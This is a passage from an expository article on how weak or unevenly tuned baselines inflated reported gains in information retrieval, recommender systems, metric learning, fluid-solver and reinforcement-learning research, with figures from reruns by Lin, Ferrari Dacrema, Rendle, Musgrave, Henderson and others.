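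The second paper's best network scored 0.272 on Robust04, against 0.238 for BM25 and 0.250 for BM25 with some extra features. The paper described these baselines as very strong. Lin got 0.253 from BM25 alone and 0.299 with query expansion. However, the paper's main experiments used a different collection, and it included Robust04 mostly for context.

The two scores for BM25 alone, 0.238 and 0.253, differ by more than the gain in the first paper. Lin cites a comparison of four search engines that all nominally implemented BM25 but differed substantially in quality because of small decisions, such as how to split text into words. A baseline's name therefore doesn't determine its score. Lin thought uneven tuning mattered even more, since researchers who tune a baseline carefully only reduce their own "amount of winning".

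Lin acknowledged that two hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem is, so Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, surveyed the literature in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). They searched eleven journals and conferences from 2005 to 2018 for papers with results on Robust04, examined 130 and extracted average precision from 109. From each paper they took the authors' best result and the best baseline if there were several, which gives every paper the benefit of the doubt.

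In 36 of the 109 papers (33%), the baseline was below the median run from 2004. In 25 papers, even the best new result was below that median. In 65 papers (60%), the best new result was below what RM3 scores with its default settings, so the problem shows up even without Lin's extensive tuning. Only six papers beat the best run from 2004, and the highest score dated from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or theory and did not aim for a high score, so these figures somewhat overstate the failure.

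If an evaluator had built a benchmark for research agents from these papers, with each paper's best result as the reference score, an agent could have "beaten" that score on 60% of the tasks by installing a free search engine and turning on an old option. Using the newest paper's score would not have helped, because the best result was nine years old.

### What survived the stronger baseline

A chart of published scores can show that weak baselines are widespread but not which methods work, so Yang and colleagues ran five neural ranking models from a public toolkit. They used each model to reorder the results of tuned BM25 with RM3. They calculated each document's final score as a weighted average of its neural score and its old score, choosing the weight on separate queries.

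Four of the five models made no significant difference. They changed average precision by −0.004 to +0.005, depending on the model and how the queries were split. The fifth, DRMM, raised average precision from 0.303 to 0.315, and this gain remained significant after a correction for testing several models. DRMM's developers had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279 over BM25. The gain was about half as large on a baseline that already scored higher than DRMM's published result.

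| System on Robust04 | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Median TREC run in 2004, title-only queries | 0.258 |
| Best network in the second paper Lin examined | 0.272 |
| DRMM, as originally published | 0.279 |
| Best network in the first paper Lin examined | 0.297 |
| Tuned BM25 with query expansion | 0.303 |
| The same, reordered with DRMM | 0.315 |
| Best TREC run in 2004 | 0.333 |
| Best published result, from 2009 | 0.369 |

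The rows differ slightly in how researchers split the queries for training and testing, so small differences between them mean little.

DRMM was the only one of the five models that clearly helped in the experiment, though in the survey alone it looked like a typical example of the problem. Its developers had compared it with a baseline around the 2004 median, and its published score was below that of untuned RM3. The experiment also doesn't prove that the other four models don't help, because it tested only one toolkit's versions of them and trained them only on TREC's relevance judgments. Yang and colleagues suspected that these judgments were too few for models designed to match meaning rather than words.

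### Lin's recantation

Lin withdrew the earlier scepticism within a year, in *The neural hype, justified!*, subtitled "a recantation", in the December 2019 issue of the same journal. Lin changed position because pretrained transformers such as BERT had arrived. Developers train these networks on large amounts of ordinary text before adapting them to a task such as ranking, so adapting them takes far fewer relevance judgments.

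Yang and colleagues' survey already mentioned one sign of the change, a new system built on BERT that scored 0.538 on a measure of the top 20 results. On the same measure, their tuned baseline scored 0.451, or 0.472 with DRMM added. The BERT system's score was 0.087 above the baseline, about four times DRMM's gain, although the two results came from separate experiments. The survey's statistics leave the BERT system out because its developers had not reported average precision.

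The survey's findings were correct for the papers it covered, but anyone who had concluded from them that neural networks would not improve search would have been proved wrong almost immediately. Similarly, if a benchmark's baselines are weak, research agents' reported gains on it are unreliable, but that is not evidence that agents cannot make real gains.

### Faster solvers for fluid equations

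Weak baselines also occur outside search engine research. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) surveyed attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow with neural networks. Conventional programs called numerical solvers can already solve these equations, so the usual reason to use a neural network is speed, and the baseline is a numerical solver.

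For a comparison to be fair, the two programs had to be equally accurate or take equally long, and the conventional solver had to be an efficient one for that equation. The first condition matters because a conventional solver divides space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but rougher answer. Suppose a solver takes 1,000 seconds on a fine grid and 1 second on a coarse one, and a neural network takes 2 seconds and is about as accurate as the coarse-grid solver. The network's developers can report that it is 500 times faster than the fine-grid solver, although the coarse-grid solver takes half as long as the network.

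McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, up to April 2023, that compared speed with a conventional solver. Of these, 76 claimed to outperform the solver, but 60 of them (79%) broke at least one of the two conditions. Of the other 16, 14 had a strong baseline and two were doubtful. The field has no shared scoreboard like TREC's, so the 79% depends on two experts' judgement of each article, although they passed articles when they were unsure. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller speed-ups.

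They also found evidence that authors leave out unfavourable comparisons. They chose a comparison group of 60 articles on a type of neural network that specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers. Only 8% of these gave the relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles that claimed a win. A survey of published comparisons therefore includes mainly wins and can't count the attempts that failed.

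McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger baselines, choosing mostly well-known articles on simple problems. In seven of the ten, the conventional solver beat the neural network. Two of the articles had claimed speed-ups of up to 1,000 times, and the survey had judged that both used an efficient solver but did not compare at equal accuracy. One of these two networks was still 7 times faster than the stronger baseline, and the other was 10 times slower.

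## Re-running published methods with equal tuning in recommender systems and metric learning

Yang and colleagues reran five ranking models against one tuned baseline. Since 2019, researchers have done larger reruns of this kind for recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or articles, and for metric learning, which trains neural networks to judge how similar two images are. Much of the progress reported in both fields disappeared in these reruns.

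### Two old ways to recommend a film

A recommender system starts from a record of which people watched, bought or rated which items. In *top-n recommendation*, it has to list the n items each person is most likely to want next. Researchers test it by hiding some of each person's choices and counting how many of the hidden choices appear in the list.

*Nearest-neighbour* methods go back to the 1990s. In the item-based version, two films are similar if many of the same people watched both, and the system recommends films similar to those a person has already watched. One common formula is:

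similarity of A and B = people who watched both / (√(viewers of A × viewers of B) + h)

The number h, the *shrink term*, keeps a few coincidental viewers from producing a high similarity score. Suppose two popular films have 100 viewers each, 50 of them in common, and two obscure films have the same two viewers. With h = 0, the popular pair scores 0.5 and the obscure pair scores 1. With h = 10, the scores become 0.45 and 0.17. A researcher who leaves h at zero is therefore testing a noticeably worse version of the same method.

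*Matrix factorisation* gives every person and every film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. If a person has the numbers (0.9, −0.2) and a film has (0.8, 0.5), the sum is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62, so the predicted rating is 0.62 stars above what the averages suggest. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them until they fit the known ratings. A penalty on large numbers (*regularisation*) stops the method from memorising those ratings. The main settings are the length of the lists, the strength of the penalty and the learning rate.

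### Neural recommenders against tuned neighbours

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, checked whether neural networks had improved on these older methods. To avoid hand-picking examples, they searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 for full-length papers that proposed a neural method for top-n recommendation, and found 18. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code ran with minimal changes and at least one of its datasets was available, with enough information to recreate the original split into training and test data. If the code was missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. Seven of the 18 papers met these criteria.

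They ran each network on the data from its original paper, with that paper's settings and mostly its metrics. They compared it with several nearest-neighbour methods, two related methods based on random walks between users and items, and a single list of the most popular items for all users. An automated search tried 35 combinations of settings for each tunable baseline. Six of the seven networks did not consistently beat these simple methods.

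The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat the best of them by 10% to 20%, but its lead over SLIM, a linear method from 2011, was much smaller. On Netflix film ratings, Mult-VAE placed 41.4% of the hidden films in its top 50 recommendations, and SLIM placed 40.0%. On the ranking measure both methods were tuned for, Mult-VAE scored 0.3756 and SLIM scored 0.3745.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the earlier study by adding two conference series and raising the search to 50 trials per baseline. Of 26 relevant papers, 12 were reproducible. Most of the researchers behind the other 14 never replied. Simple methods outperformed eight of the 12 networks. After matrix factorisation and linear models were added to the baselines, only Mult-VAE was clearly better than all of them, and only on one dataset.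 The experiments took 41,000 training runs and 253 days of computing time, which helps to explain why so many researchers copy a baseline's score or settings instead of tuning it.

The extended study also shows how a weak baseline spreads. CDL, a 2015 network, recommends scientific articles. On one dataset, its list of 50 suggestions contained 5.8% of the articles the researchers had hidden. CVAE, a 2017 network that used CDL as its main baseline, reached 8.1%. But a nearest-neighbour method that compares the content of the articles, which CVAE's developers hadn't tested, reached 19.9%. The networks did win in one of the four configurations, on a very sparse dataset with a single known article per reader.

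Neural Collaborative Filtering (NCF), also from 2017, had more influence, because most later neural recommenders used it as a baseline. In its standard test, the system must pick one hidden item out of a sample of others. On data from Pinterest, NCF ranked the hidden item in its top ten for 87.2% of users, and item-based nearest neighbours did so for 87.4%. NCF's developers had tuned only the number of neighbours in their nearest-neighbour baseline. On a dataset of a million film ratings, NCF reached 71.2%, ahead of the best simple method at 67.2% but just behind SLIM at 71.6%. A later method that beat NCF by a small margin might therefore not have beaten SLIM.

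Recommender research has no agreed reference method that would expose this. *RecBaselines2023* (2023) collected 903 papers, which used about six baselines each and 363 different ones in total. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists similar problems in clinical prediction, cell biology and time-series forecasting.

### Faults that tuning would not fix

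In seven of the 12 reproducible papers, the researchers also made an error unrelated to baseline settings, which was to choose when to stop training by looking at the test data. A network's accuracy varies from one pass through the training data to the next, so picking the pass with the best test result inflates its score. In some cases the best values for different metrics came from different passes, so no single trained network may have achieved all the published scores. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used separate validation data to decide when to stop. The networks may therefore have lost part of their advantage in the rerun because their scores were no longer inflated this way, and the rest because the baselines were stronger.

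SpectralCF, a 2018 network, had a more serious fault. On its developers' training and test files, it found 50% more of the hidden films than the best baseline. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that the pattern of film popularity differed greatly between the two files, although the paper described a random split. When they split the same ratings at random and retuned the network, its top 20 recommendations included 18.4% of the hidden films, compared with 18.5% for a list of the most popular films and 29.1% for the best nearest-neighbour or random-walk method. The developers didn't explain the discrepancy.

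Another comparison used an unsuitable test. A network called DELF did far better than every baseline on a dataset of music purchases. More than half of the items in the test data never appeared in the training data, so no method could learn anything about them from past choices. DELF happened to put these unknown items at the top of its lists. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues removed them from the test, DELF fell below the matrix factorisation and linear baselines.

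An untuned baseline looks worse than it is, and a larger hyperparameter search will fix that. The search won't reveal a bug or a faulty data split, which can favor either the baseline or the new method. For example, an evaluator who gave every method 1,000 tuning trials on the supplied SpectralCF files would still have compared them on a faulty split.

### Five years of wrong scores on MovieLens

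The errors can persist even on a standard benchmark that many groups use, such as MovieLens 10M, a public set of ten million film ratings. Researchers hide a random 10% of the ratings, predict them, and report the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical error in stars, with extra weight on large errors. For five years, papers at leading conferences reported steady improvements on this benchmark.

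Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) reran the old baselines in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*. Koren was on the team that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition that ran from 2006 to 2009 on the same kind of problem. The published scores for matrix factorisation in the table below come from papers that used it as a baseline for newer methods.

| Method | Published error | Error in the rerun |
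|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, under the name RSVD | 0.8256 | 0.7720 |
| The same method, under the name Biased MF | 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best new method, from 2017 | 0.7634 | not rerun |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, plus the date of each rating | – | 0.7587 |
| The same, plus which films each person rated | – | 0.7523 |
| The same, plus which people rated each film | – | 0.7485 |

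Bayesian matrix factorisation, which averages over many plausible sets of parameter values instead of using one, had been among the worst methods on the published chart. With careful setup, it equalled the best. Its error fell by 0.056, about three times the total improvement of 0.018 reported for new methods between 2013 and 2017.

The models in the last three rows add ideas that were about ten years old. The last two also used information about which films each person had rated in the test data, but not the ratings. Rendle and colleagues say that withholding this information made the results slightly worse. The result for Bayesian matrix factorisation on its own doesn't depend on it. If an evaluator had used 0.7634 as the reference score for a research agent in 2018, the agent could have set a record just by adding the dates.

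There were already reasons to doubt the published scores. RSVD and Biased MF are the same method, but their scores differed by 0.023. The Bayesian version had been the best way of fitting matrix factorisation on the Netflix data, but it appeared to be one of the worst on MovieLens. Rendle and colleagues could not determine exactly what had gone wrong in each case. The order of the training data or the code could have differed, as well as the hyperparameters, so the 0.056 may include implementation errors as well as poor tuning.

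No one has to have cheated for this to happen. The papers followed accepted practice, but the usual checks don't detect a badly run baseline:

- *Statistical significance.* One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorisation. The score was wrong by about 140 times that amount, because the standard deviation measures only how much the result varies within a single setup.
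- *Reproducibility.* The data were public and the test was simple. Anyone who reran the same code with the same settings would have got the same poor result.
- *Hyperparameter search.* A search can't find good settings outside its range. It also leaves out choices that specialists make without thinking about them, such as shuffling the data or choosing the size of the initial random numbers.

Experience mattered more than the number of trials. For ordinary matrix factorisation, Rendle and colleagues tried only eight combinations of settings (four penalties and two learning rates), but they chose values that had worked in the Netflix Prize. With 64 numbers representing each user and item, the error was already 0.7756. Increasing this to 512 numbers reduced the error by only 0.0036.

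Even specialists needed years to learn how to run matrix factorisation well on the Netflix data. Its published error fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 as competitors kept adjusting it. That 0.011 improvement is slightly more than the leading entry gained between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Netflix Prize competitors had a reason to improve an old method because only the final error counted, whereas a researcher who improves an old method on MovieLens has little to publish.

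### Every method can win

Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone’s a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, tested how much a researcher could gain by tuning a proposed model but not its baselines. They ran seven neural recommenders on three datasets, first with settings picked arbitrarily from a plausible range and then after an automated search of 10 to 50 trials. On every dataset, the worst of the tuned models beat the best of the untuned ones. A researcher proposing any of the seven could therefore have reported that it beat the other six, simply by tuning only that model.

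On film ratings, the tuned networks scored between 0.100 and 0.300 on a measure of ranking quality, and the untuned ones between 0.006 and 0.071. Tuning raised Mult-VAE's score from 0.006 to 0.294. A list of the most popular films, which ignores the user, scored 0.162. Two of the tuned networks scored lower than that list, but would still have appeared to beat the state of the art when compared with the untuned networks. A linear method called EASE-R, which has only one setting that matters, would have come first on all three datasets. Even with an arbitrary value for that setting, it would have ranked near the middle of the tuned networks.

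Real baselines are probably not this bad. Researchers usually take a baseline's settings from its original paper or use the defaults in its code, which someone has normally tested on some dataset. The experiment shows the largest effect one-sided tuning could have, and the typical effect is likely smaller.

It is hard to tell from the papers how common the practice is. Among 21 papers from leading conferences in 2022, Shehzad and Jannach found only two that gave the search ranges and final settings for every method and dataset. Six gave no information about baseline tuning. Ten had working links to code, but none of the repositories included code for the baselines or the search. Researchers may have tuned their baselines without reporting it, and Shehzad and Jannach acknowledge similar omissions in their own earlier papers.

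Their experiment also ran into implementation errors. They had planned to test every neural method in a public software library, but some of the library's versions scored about a tenth of what the original papers reported. They left those versions out and reported the problem to the library's developers. If they had included the faulty versions, the coding errors would have looked like an enormous tuning effect.

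More recent reruns suggest that the problem has persisted. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined recommenders built on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data step by step and are used in many image generators. In the version of the study published in 2026, well-tuned simpler methods consistently beat even the scores reported in the original papers.

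Benigni and colleagues also argue that diffusion models are poorly suited to top-n recommendation. An image generator is useful because it can produce many different pictures, while a top-n recommender has to identify the particular items a person will choose. The recommenders they analysed made very little use of their generative ability. This would explain why tuning didn't fix their poor performance, though it doesn't rule out diffusion models for other kinds of recommendation.

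*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that try to infer the purpose behind a person's choices. Most of the original papers compared these networks mainly with other recent ones, but the study found that older, simpler methods were highly competitive.

### The same test in metric learning

In metric learning, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that embeddings of the same kind of image lie close together and others lie far apart. Embeddings can be used to recognise categories that were not in the training data. For example, a face-recognition system can compare two photographs of someone whose face was not in that data.

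The three usual datasets contain images of birds (CUB200), cars (Cars196) and products from online shops (Stanford Online Products). Researchers train on half of the categories and test on the other half. The most common score is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same category.

Most papers in the field propose a new *loss function*, the formula that tells the network during training how far it is from the goal. Two loss functions from 2006 serve as standard baselines. The *contrastive loss* pulls pairs of images from the same category together and pushes other pairs apart until they reach a certain distance. The *triplet loss* compares an image with one from the same category and one from another:

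loss = max(0, distance to same category − distance to other category + margin)

If the distances are 0.4 and 0.9 and the margin is 0.1, the loss is zero and these images cause no change to the network. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.5, so training keeps adjusting the network to widen the gap between the two distances. When every embedding has length 1, no two can be more than 2 apart, so a margin of 1 is very strict.

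Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined how papers had arrived at improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. Many of the papers cited scores for these baselines instead of running them, and some of those low scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose version of the two baselines had an implementation error and a tuning error. The code left out most of the available comparisons. With 32 images at a time, it would have used 16 of the 496 pairs. The triplet margin was also set to 1, although the best value is usually about 0.1. A hyperparameter search would have corrected the margin but not the missing pairs.

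Simple arithmetic could have exposed such baselines. Suppose a new method is reported to recognise 65% of the birds, more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss. The baseline must then be below 32.5%. But GoogleNet, the weakest of the networks these papers commonly used, reaches 41.1% before any metric learning.

The comparisons had other faults too:

- *Unequal networks.* One widely cited paper from 2017 used a network called ResNet50, while its competitors had used GoogleNet. ResNet50 was already 7.6 points ahead on birds and 9.6 on cars before any metric learning.
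- *Undisclosed changes.* Some papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but their code used a more effective one. In a 2019 paper, the code froze part of the network during training. A comment in the code said that this added 2 points on birds, but the paper didn't mention it.
- *Selection on the test set.* Most papers had no validation data. They checked the test score at intervals during training and published the highest.
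- *Misleading metrics.* One popular measure gave networks with random weights 73 to 81 points out of 100 on the shop products, because it rewards datasets with many categories. The usual nearest-neighbour score, meanwhile, is the same whether only the closest image is right or the closest ten are.

Musgrave and colleagues then tested 14 methods, including both baselines, under one protocol. Every method used the same network, cropping, embedding size and optimiser. An automated search tried 50 combinations of each loss function's settings. For each combination, they split the training categories into four parts and trained four times, each time validating on a different part and training on the other three. This made 200 training runs per method and dataset. They used the test categories only at the end, averaging ten runs with the best settings. They also added a stricter metric, which covers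 as many of the nearest images as there are correct matches and gives more credit when the correct ones come first.

This table shows the share of test images with a nearest neighbour from the right category:

| | CUB200 | Cars196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet loss (2006) | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
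| Average of 11 newer methods (2016–2019) | 66.1% | 83.2% | 74.6% |
| Best of the newer methods | 67.7% | 85.5% | 76.2% |

The average leaves out FastAP, a 2019 method that did unusually badly in this setup. On birds, none of the newer methods beat the contrastive loss. On cars and products, the best of them beat it by 3.7 and 3.1 points (4% to 5% in relative terms). On the stricter metric, the best newer method led by 0.2 points on birds, 3.2 on cars and 3.0 on products.

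Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend since 2006 as roughly flat, and it is flat compared with the published claims. But the 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.6 points, so random seeds don't explain the leads on cars and products. Metric-learning papers had overstated their gains over the old baselines, and they had consistently left out CosFace and ArcFace, two of the best methods, which came from face recognition.

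Musgrave and colleagues describe two similar comparisons that other groups made at about the same time. Fehervari and colleagues (2019) compared loss functions under more equal conditions but mostly tested methods from 2017 or earlier. Roth and colleagues (2020) covered many loss functions and found many of the same flaws, but they searched only a small grid around the settings in the original papers. Neither group dealt with selection on the test set. Musgrave and colleagues report that their own wider search made the differences between loss functions much smaller. One would expect this if some loss functions had better settings than others in the earlier comparisons.

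### Whether the reruns were fair

These reruns are open to the same objection as the original papers, because whoever reruns a method may tune it badly. Rendle and colleagues concede that the newer methods on MovieLens might also improve with more care.

The objection is weak against the MovieLens and diffusion results, because the researchers compared their tuned baselines with scores published by the new methods' inventors, who had a strong incentive to tune their own methods well. If the new methods could do better still, the true gap between old and new remains unknown, but the published comparisons were not evidence of an advance.

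It applies somewhat more to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, who searched for the baselines' settings but, except for SpectralCF, took the networks' settings from the original papers. They argue that this is fair because they also used the same data and procedure as those papers. However, some of the networks' inventors had used the test data to decide when to stop training, and their settings may not be best for a network that stops according to validation data. A new search for the networks' settings could have closed some of the gap, but it would have taken a lot of computation and seems unlikely to have reversed most of the 11 results, several of which had wide margins.

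Musgrave and colleagues were the most at risk of underrating a method, because they ran every method in their own code, with one network, one optimiser and one batch size (the number of images the network sees at a time). In their results, for example, FastAP trailed most of the other methods on bird images with a batch size of 32, but matched them with a batch size of 256. A researcher who saw only the main results would have concluded that FastAP was a poor method. Other methods might likewise do better with a different network or a longer embedding.

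Holding the network fixed is still the only way to tell whether the loss function caused an improvement. An image-search system that switches to ResNet50 may well be better, and someone who needs one should use it, but the improvement shouldn't be credited to the loss function. The same problem arises when a research agent changes several things at once, because the finished program's score can't show which change helped.

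Reruns also differ in how closely they follow the original. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) reviewed 51 papers from a conference track for reruns and found that they often rebuild the main model and add new algorithms, metrics or variations instead of strictly repeating the experiment. A method that fails in such a study may therefore have been tested on a somewhat different task from the original.

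### What counts as an equal budget

Giving every method 50 trials favours methods with few settings. EASE-R has one setting that matters, and 50 trials cover it thoroughly. A network with eight settings and three plausible values for each has 6,561 combinations, so 50 trials cover less than 1% of them. Usually only a few of the settings matter much, which reduces the network's disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

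The networks are at a greater disadvantage when the tuning budget is measured in computing time. On a dataset of a million film ratings, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues needed four hours to train NCF once and about 12 seconds to train EASE-R. Fifty trials of NCF would take 200 hours, enough time for about 60,000 trials of EASE-R. Another network, DMF, took almost five days to train once.

There is still a good argument for equal budgets, because how much tuning a method needs is part of how good it is. If a network needs 1,000 trials to outperform a linear method that works with almost no tuning, most people should use the linear method. An equal budget is therefore the right test for someone choosing a method to use. Someone who wants to know whether a new idea can ever improve on an old one should tune both until further trials stop helping. Both people can get their answer from the curve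 of expected score against tuning budget that Dodge and colleagues proposed.

Researchers sometimes confuse equal tuning with equal settings. One paper that Shehzad and Jannach reviewed gave every method an embedding of the same length "for fair comparison". But the best length varies between methods, so a shared length can favour some of them, and authors are likely to pick one that suits their own method. Musgrave and colleagues also used one embedding length for every method, to isolate the effect of the loss function, and this may have put some methods at a disadvantage.

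Two searches with the same number of trials can still be unequal, because the result depends on which settings are tried. The eight combinations that Rendle and colleagues tried on MovieLens were more useful than a large search in the wrong range. Their years of experience with the method were in effect part of its tuning budget, but nobody counts such experience in trials or hours. Experience usually favours old methods, whose good settings are widely known, but only if the researcher running the baseline knows those settings.

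Chance can also affect results. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that the best settings in reinforcement learning can depend strongly on the random seeds used during tuning, so a search may pick settings that suit only those seeds. Recommender researchers often split their data into training and test sets at random. *The Effect of Random Seeds for Data Splitting on Recommendation Accuracy* (Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues) found that 26 of 39 papers from one conference in 2022 had split their data in a way that requires a seed.

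These complications matter for close results, such as the 0.4-point difference between NCF and SLIM on film ratings. Changing the budget, the search range or the dataset could reverse a difference that small, and *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) notes that independent evaluations often find no clear winner across datasets. None of the complications is large enough to validate a 100% improvement over a baseline that was missing most of its training pairs.

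The researchers who did these reruns disagree about the remedy. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues want authors to include several types of baseline and tune all of them for each dataset. Rendle and colleagues would rather discourage authors from running many baselines, because people who don't know a method well tend to run it badly. They propose standard benchmarks on which specialists in each method keep improving its score, so that new papers can safely cite that score. But MovieLens 10M was a standard benchmark, and its baseline scores were wrong for years because nobody gained anything by correcting them. So copying a reference score is safest where people have also competed to improve the old methods, as they did for the Netflix Prize. Elsewhere an evaluator has to tune the baseline, preferably with help from someone who has used it before.

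## Repeated runs and corrected baselines in reinforcement learning

Random seeds explained little of the error in the recommender and metric-learning comparisons. But in reinforcement learning, two runs of the same code can differ by more than the gain a paper reports, so researchers have had to address noise and weak baselines together. Since 2025, they have found both problems in research on language models, which developers now train partly by reinforcement learning.

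*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, such as moving a joystick, receives a reward, such as points in a game, and adjusts its neural network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Most other machine learning uses training data fixed in advance, but here the program generates its own data by acting, so small chance differences early in training can grow into large ones. For example, a simulated robot might happen to take two steps in its first minute, earn a reward and practise stepping from then on. In a second run, identical except for the seed, it might fall over, earn a little reward for sliding on its stomach, and spend the rest of training getting better at sliding.

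### Ten identical runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm, TRPO, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different methods, and a significance test gave p = 0.0016. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five runs or fewer.

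The experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but the p-value does not reliably indicate how often they do. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split has about a 0.8% chance of being drawn at random.

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two methods at the usual 5% threshold. By a standard calculation, that takes about 17 runs of each method if the difference is as large as the standard deviation between runs, and about 64 if it is half as large. With five runs of each, the difference has to be about two standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Researchers who use five runs will therefore miss many real improvements and, because of the winner's curse, overestimate the ones they find.

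### One algorithm in several codebases

Henderson and colleagues also compared three public versions of TRPO, using the same settings and five runs of each. The scores are total rewards on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

| Version of TRPO | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors' code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

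A researcher who tested a new method on HalfCheetah against the OpenAI version would have had a baseline about a tenth as good as the original. On Hopper, the same version scored highest, so a codebase's general reputation does not guarantee a good baseline on a particular task. Changing a single setting could weaken a baseline as much. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO, a newer algorithm, a larger policy network and changed nothing else, its score on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61.

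Differences in code can also lead researchers to credit the wrong idea. TRPO and PPO both try to limit how much the policy changes in one update, because a large change can wreck what the program has learned. TRPO calculates an explicit limit, while PPO uses *clipping*, a rule that takes less computation and removes the incentive to move the policy beyond a certain range. PPO scored better, and researchers generally credited clipping. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other details in PPO's standard code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescaled the rewards and, on some tasks, gradually lowered the learning rate.

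They therefore tested both algorithms with and without these details, training at least 80 programs for each score:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison was between the first row and the last, which puts PPO ahead by 501, 470 and 220 points. When neither algorithm has the details, PPO's lead is −56, 99 and 88. When both have them, its lead is 242, 47 and −224. Most of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the details, and the better algorithm depends on the task.

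The corrected comparison is also biased, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of implementation details for TRPO but took PPO's from the existing code. This extra tuning may account for part of TRPO's lead on Humanoid. They ran the same search for a version of PPO without clipping, which roughly matched ordinary PPO on Hopper and Humanoid but did worse on Walker2d.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, now teaches that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". That is sensible advice for writing a working program, but less helpful for judging a new idea, which requires separating the idea from its implementation. Engstrom and colleagues needed at least 960 training runs to do that for this one table.

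### An older method with adjusted settings

Changing a few settings can sometimes remove a newer method's lead. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced SimPLe, a program that learns to predict a game's next screen and then uses those predictions to practise. SimPLe was designed to learn from little experience, and it did well after about 100,000 actions in the real game, or two hours of play. The paper compared it mainly with Rainbow, the 2017 program whose scores Toromanoff and colleagues later rescaled.

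SimPLe's developers had tuned Rainbow by trying 12 combinations of settings with five runs of each, which is more than many authors do for a baseline. However, they tuned it on only one game, Pong, and judged the settings after a million actions, ten times as many as in the main comparison. They also searched a narrow range, trying only 1 and 3 for the number of steps of actual reward the program adds up before it uses its own estimate of later reward.

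van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, set that number to 20. They also had Rainbow learn after every action instead of every fourth, and start learning from its stored experience after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. With these changes Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 actions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It also needed less computation, since it learned from 3.2 million stored examples while SimPLe used 15.2 million imagined ones.

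They had expected a result like this. A program that replays its real experience is in effect using a model that is never wrong, at least about situations it has already encountered. SimPLe also started its simulated play from real situations, so its imperfect predictions could add little.

Rainbow beat SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games, which is weaker evidence than the medians suggest. A fair coin would land heads at least 17 times in 26 flips about 8% of the time. The rerun showed that SimPLe's published lead depended on Rainbow's settings, but it doesn't prove that Rainbow was the better method. Van Hasselt and colleagues added that they had not tuned Rainbow exhaustively and expected it could do better.

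### A hundred runs per game

The adjusted Rainbow, known as DER, became a baseline for later work on Atari 100k, a benchmark that uses the same 26 games. Most papers on the benchmark used three or five runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran DER and four other programs 100 times on every game. These runs and some further checks took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of computing on one graphics processor.

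The 100 runs gave strong evidence that DER was better than CURL, one of the four, when both programs were scored at the end of training. CURL had earlier appeared to be better because its developers had evaluated it ten times during training and reported the highest score. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

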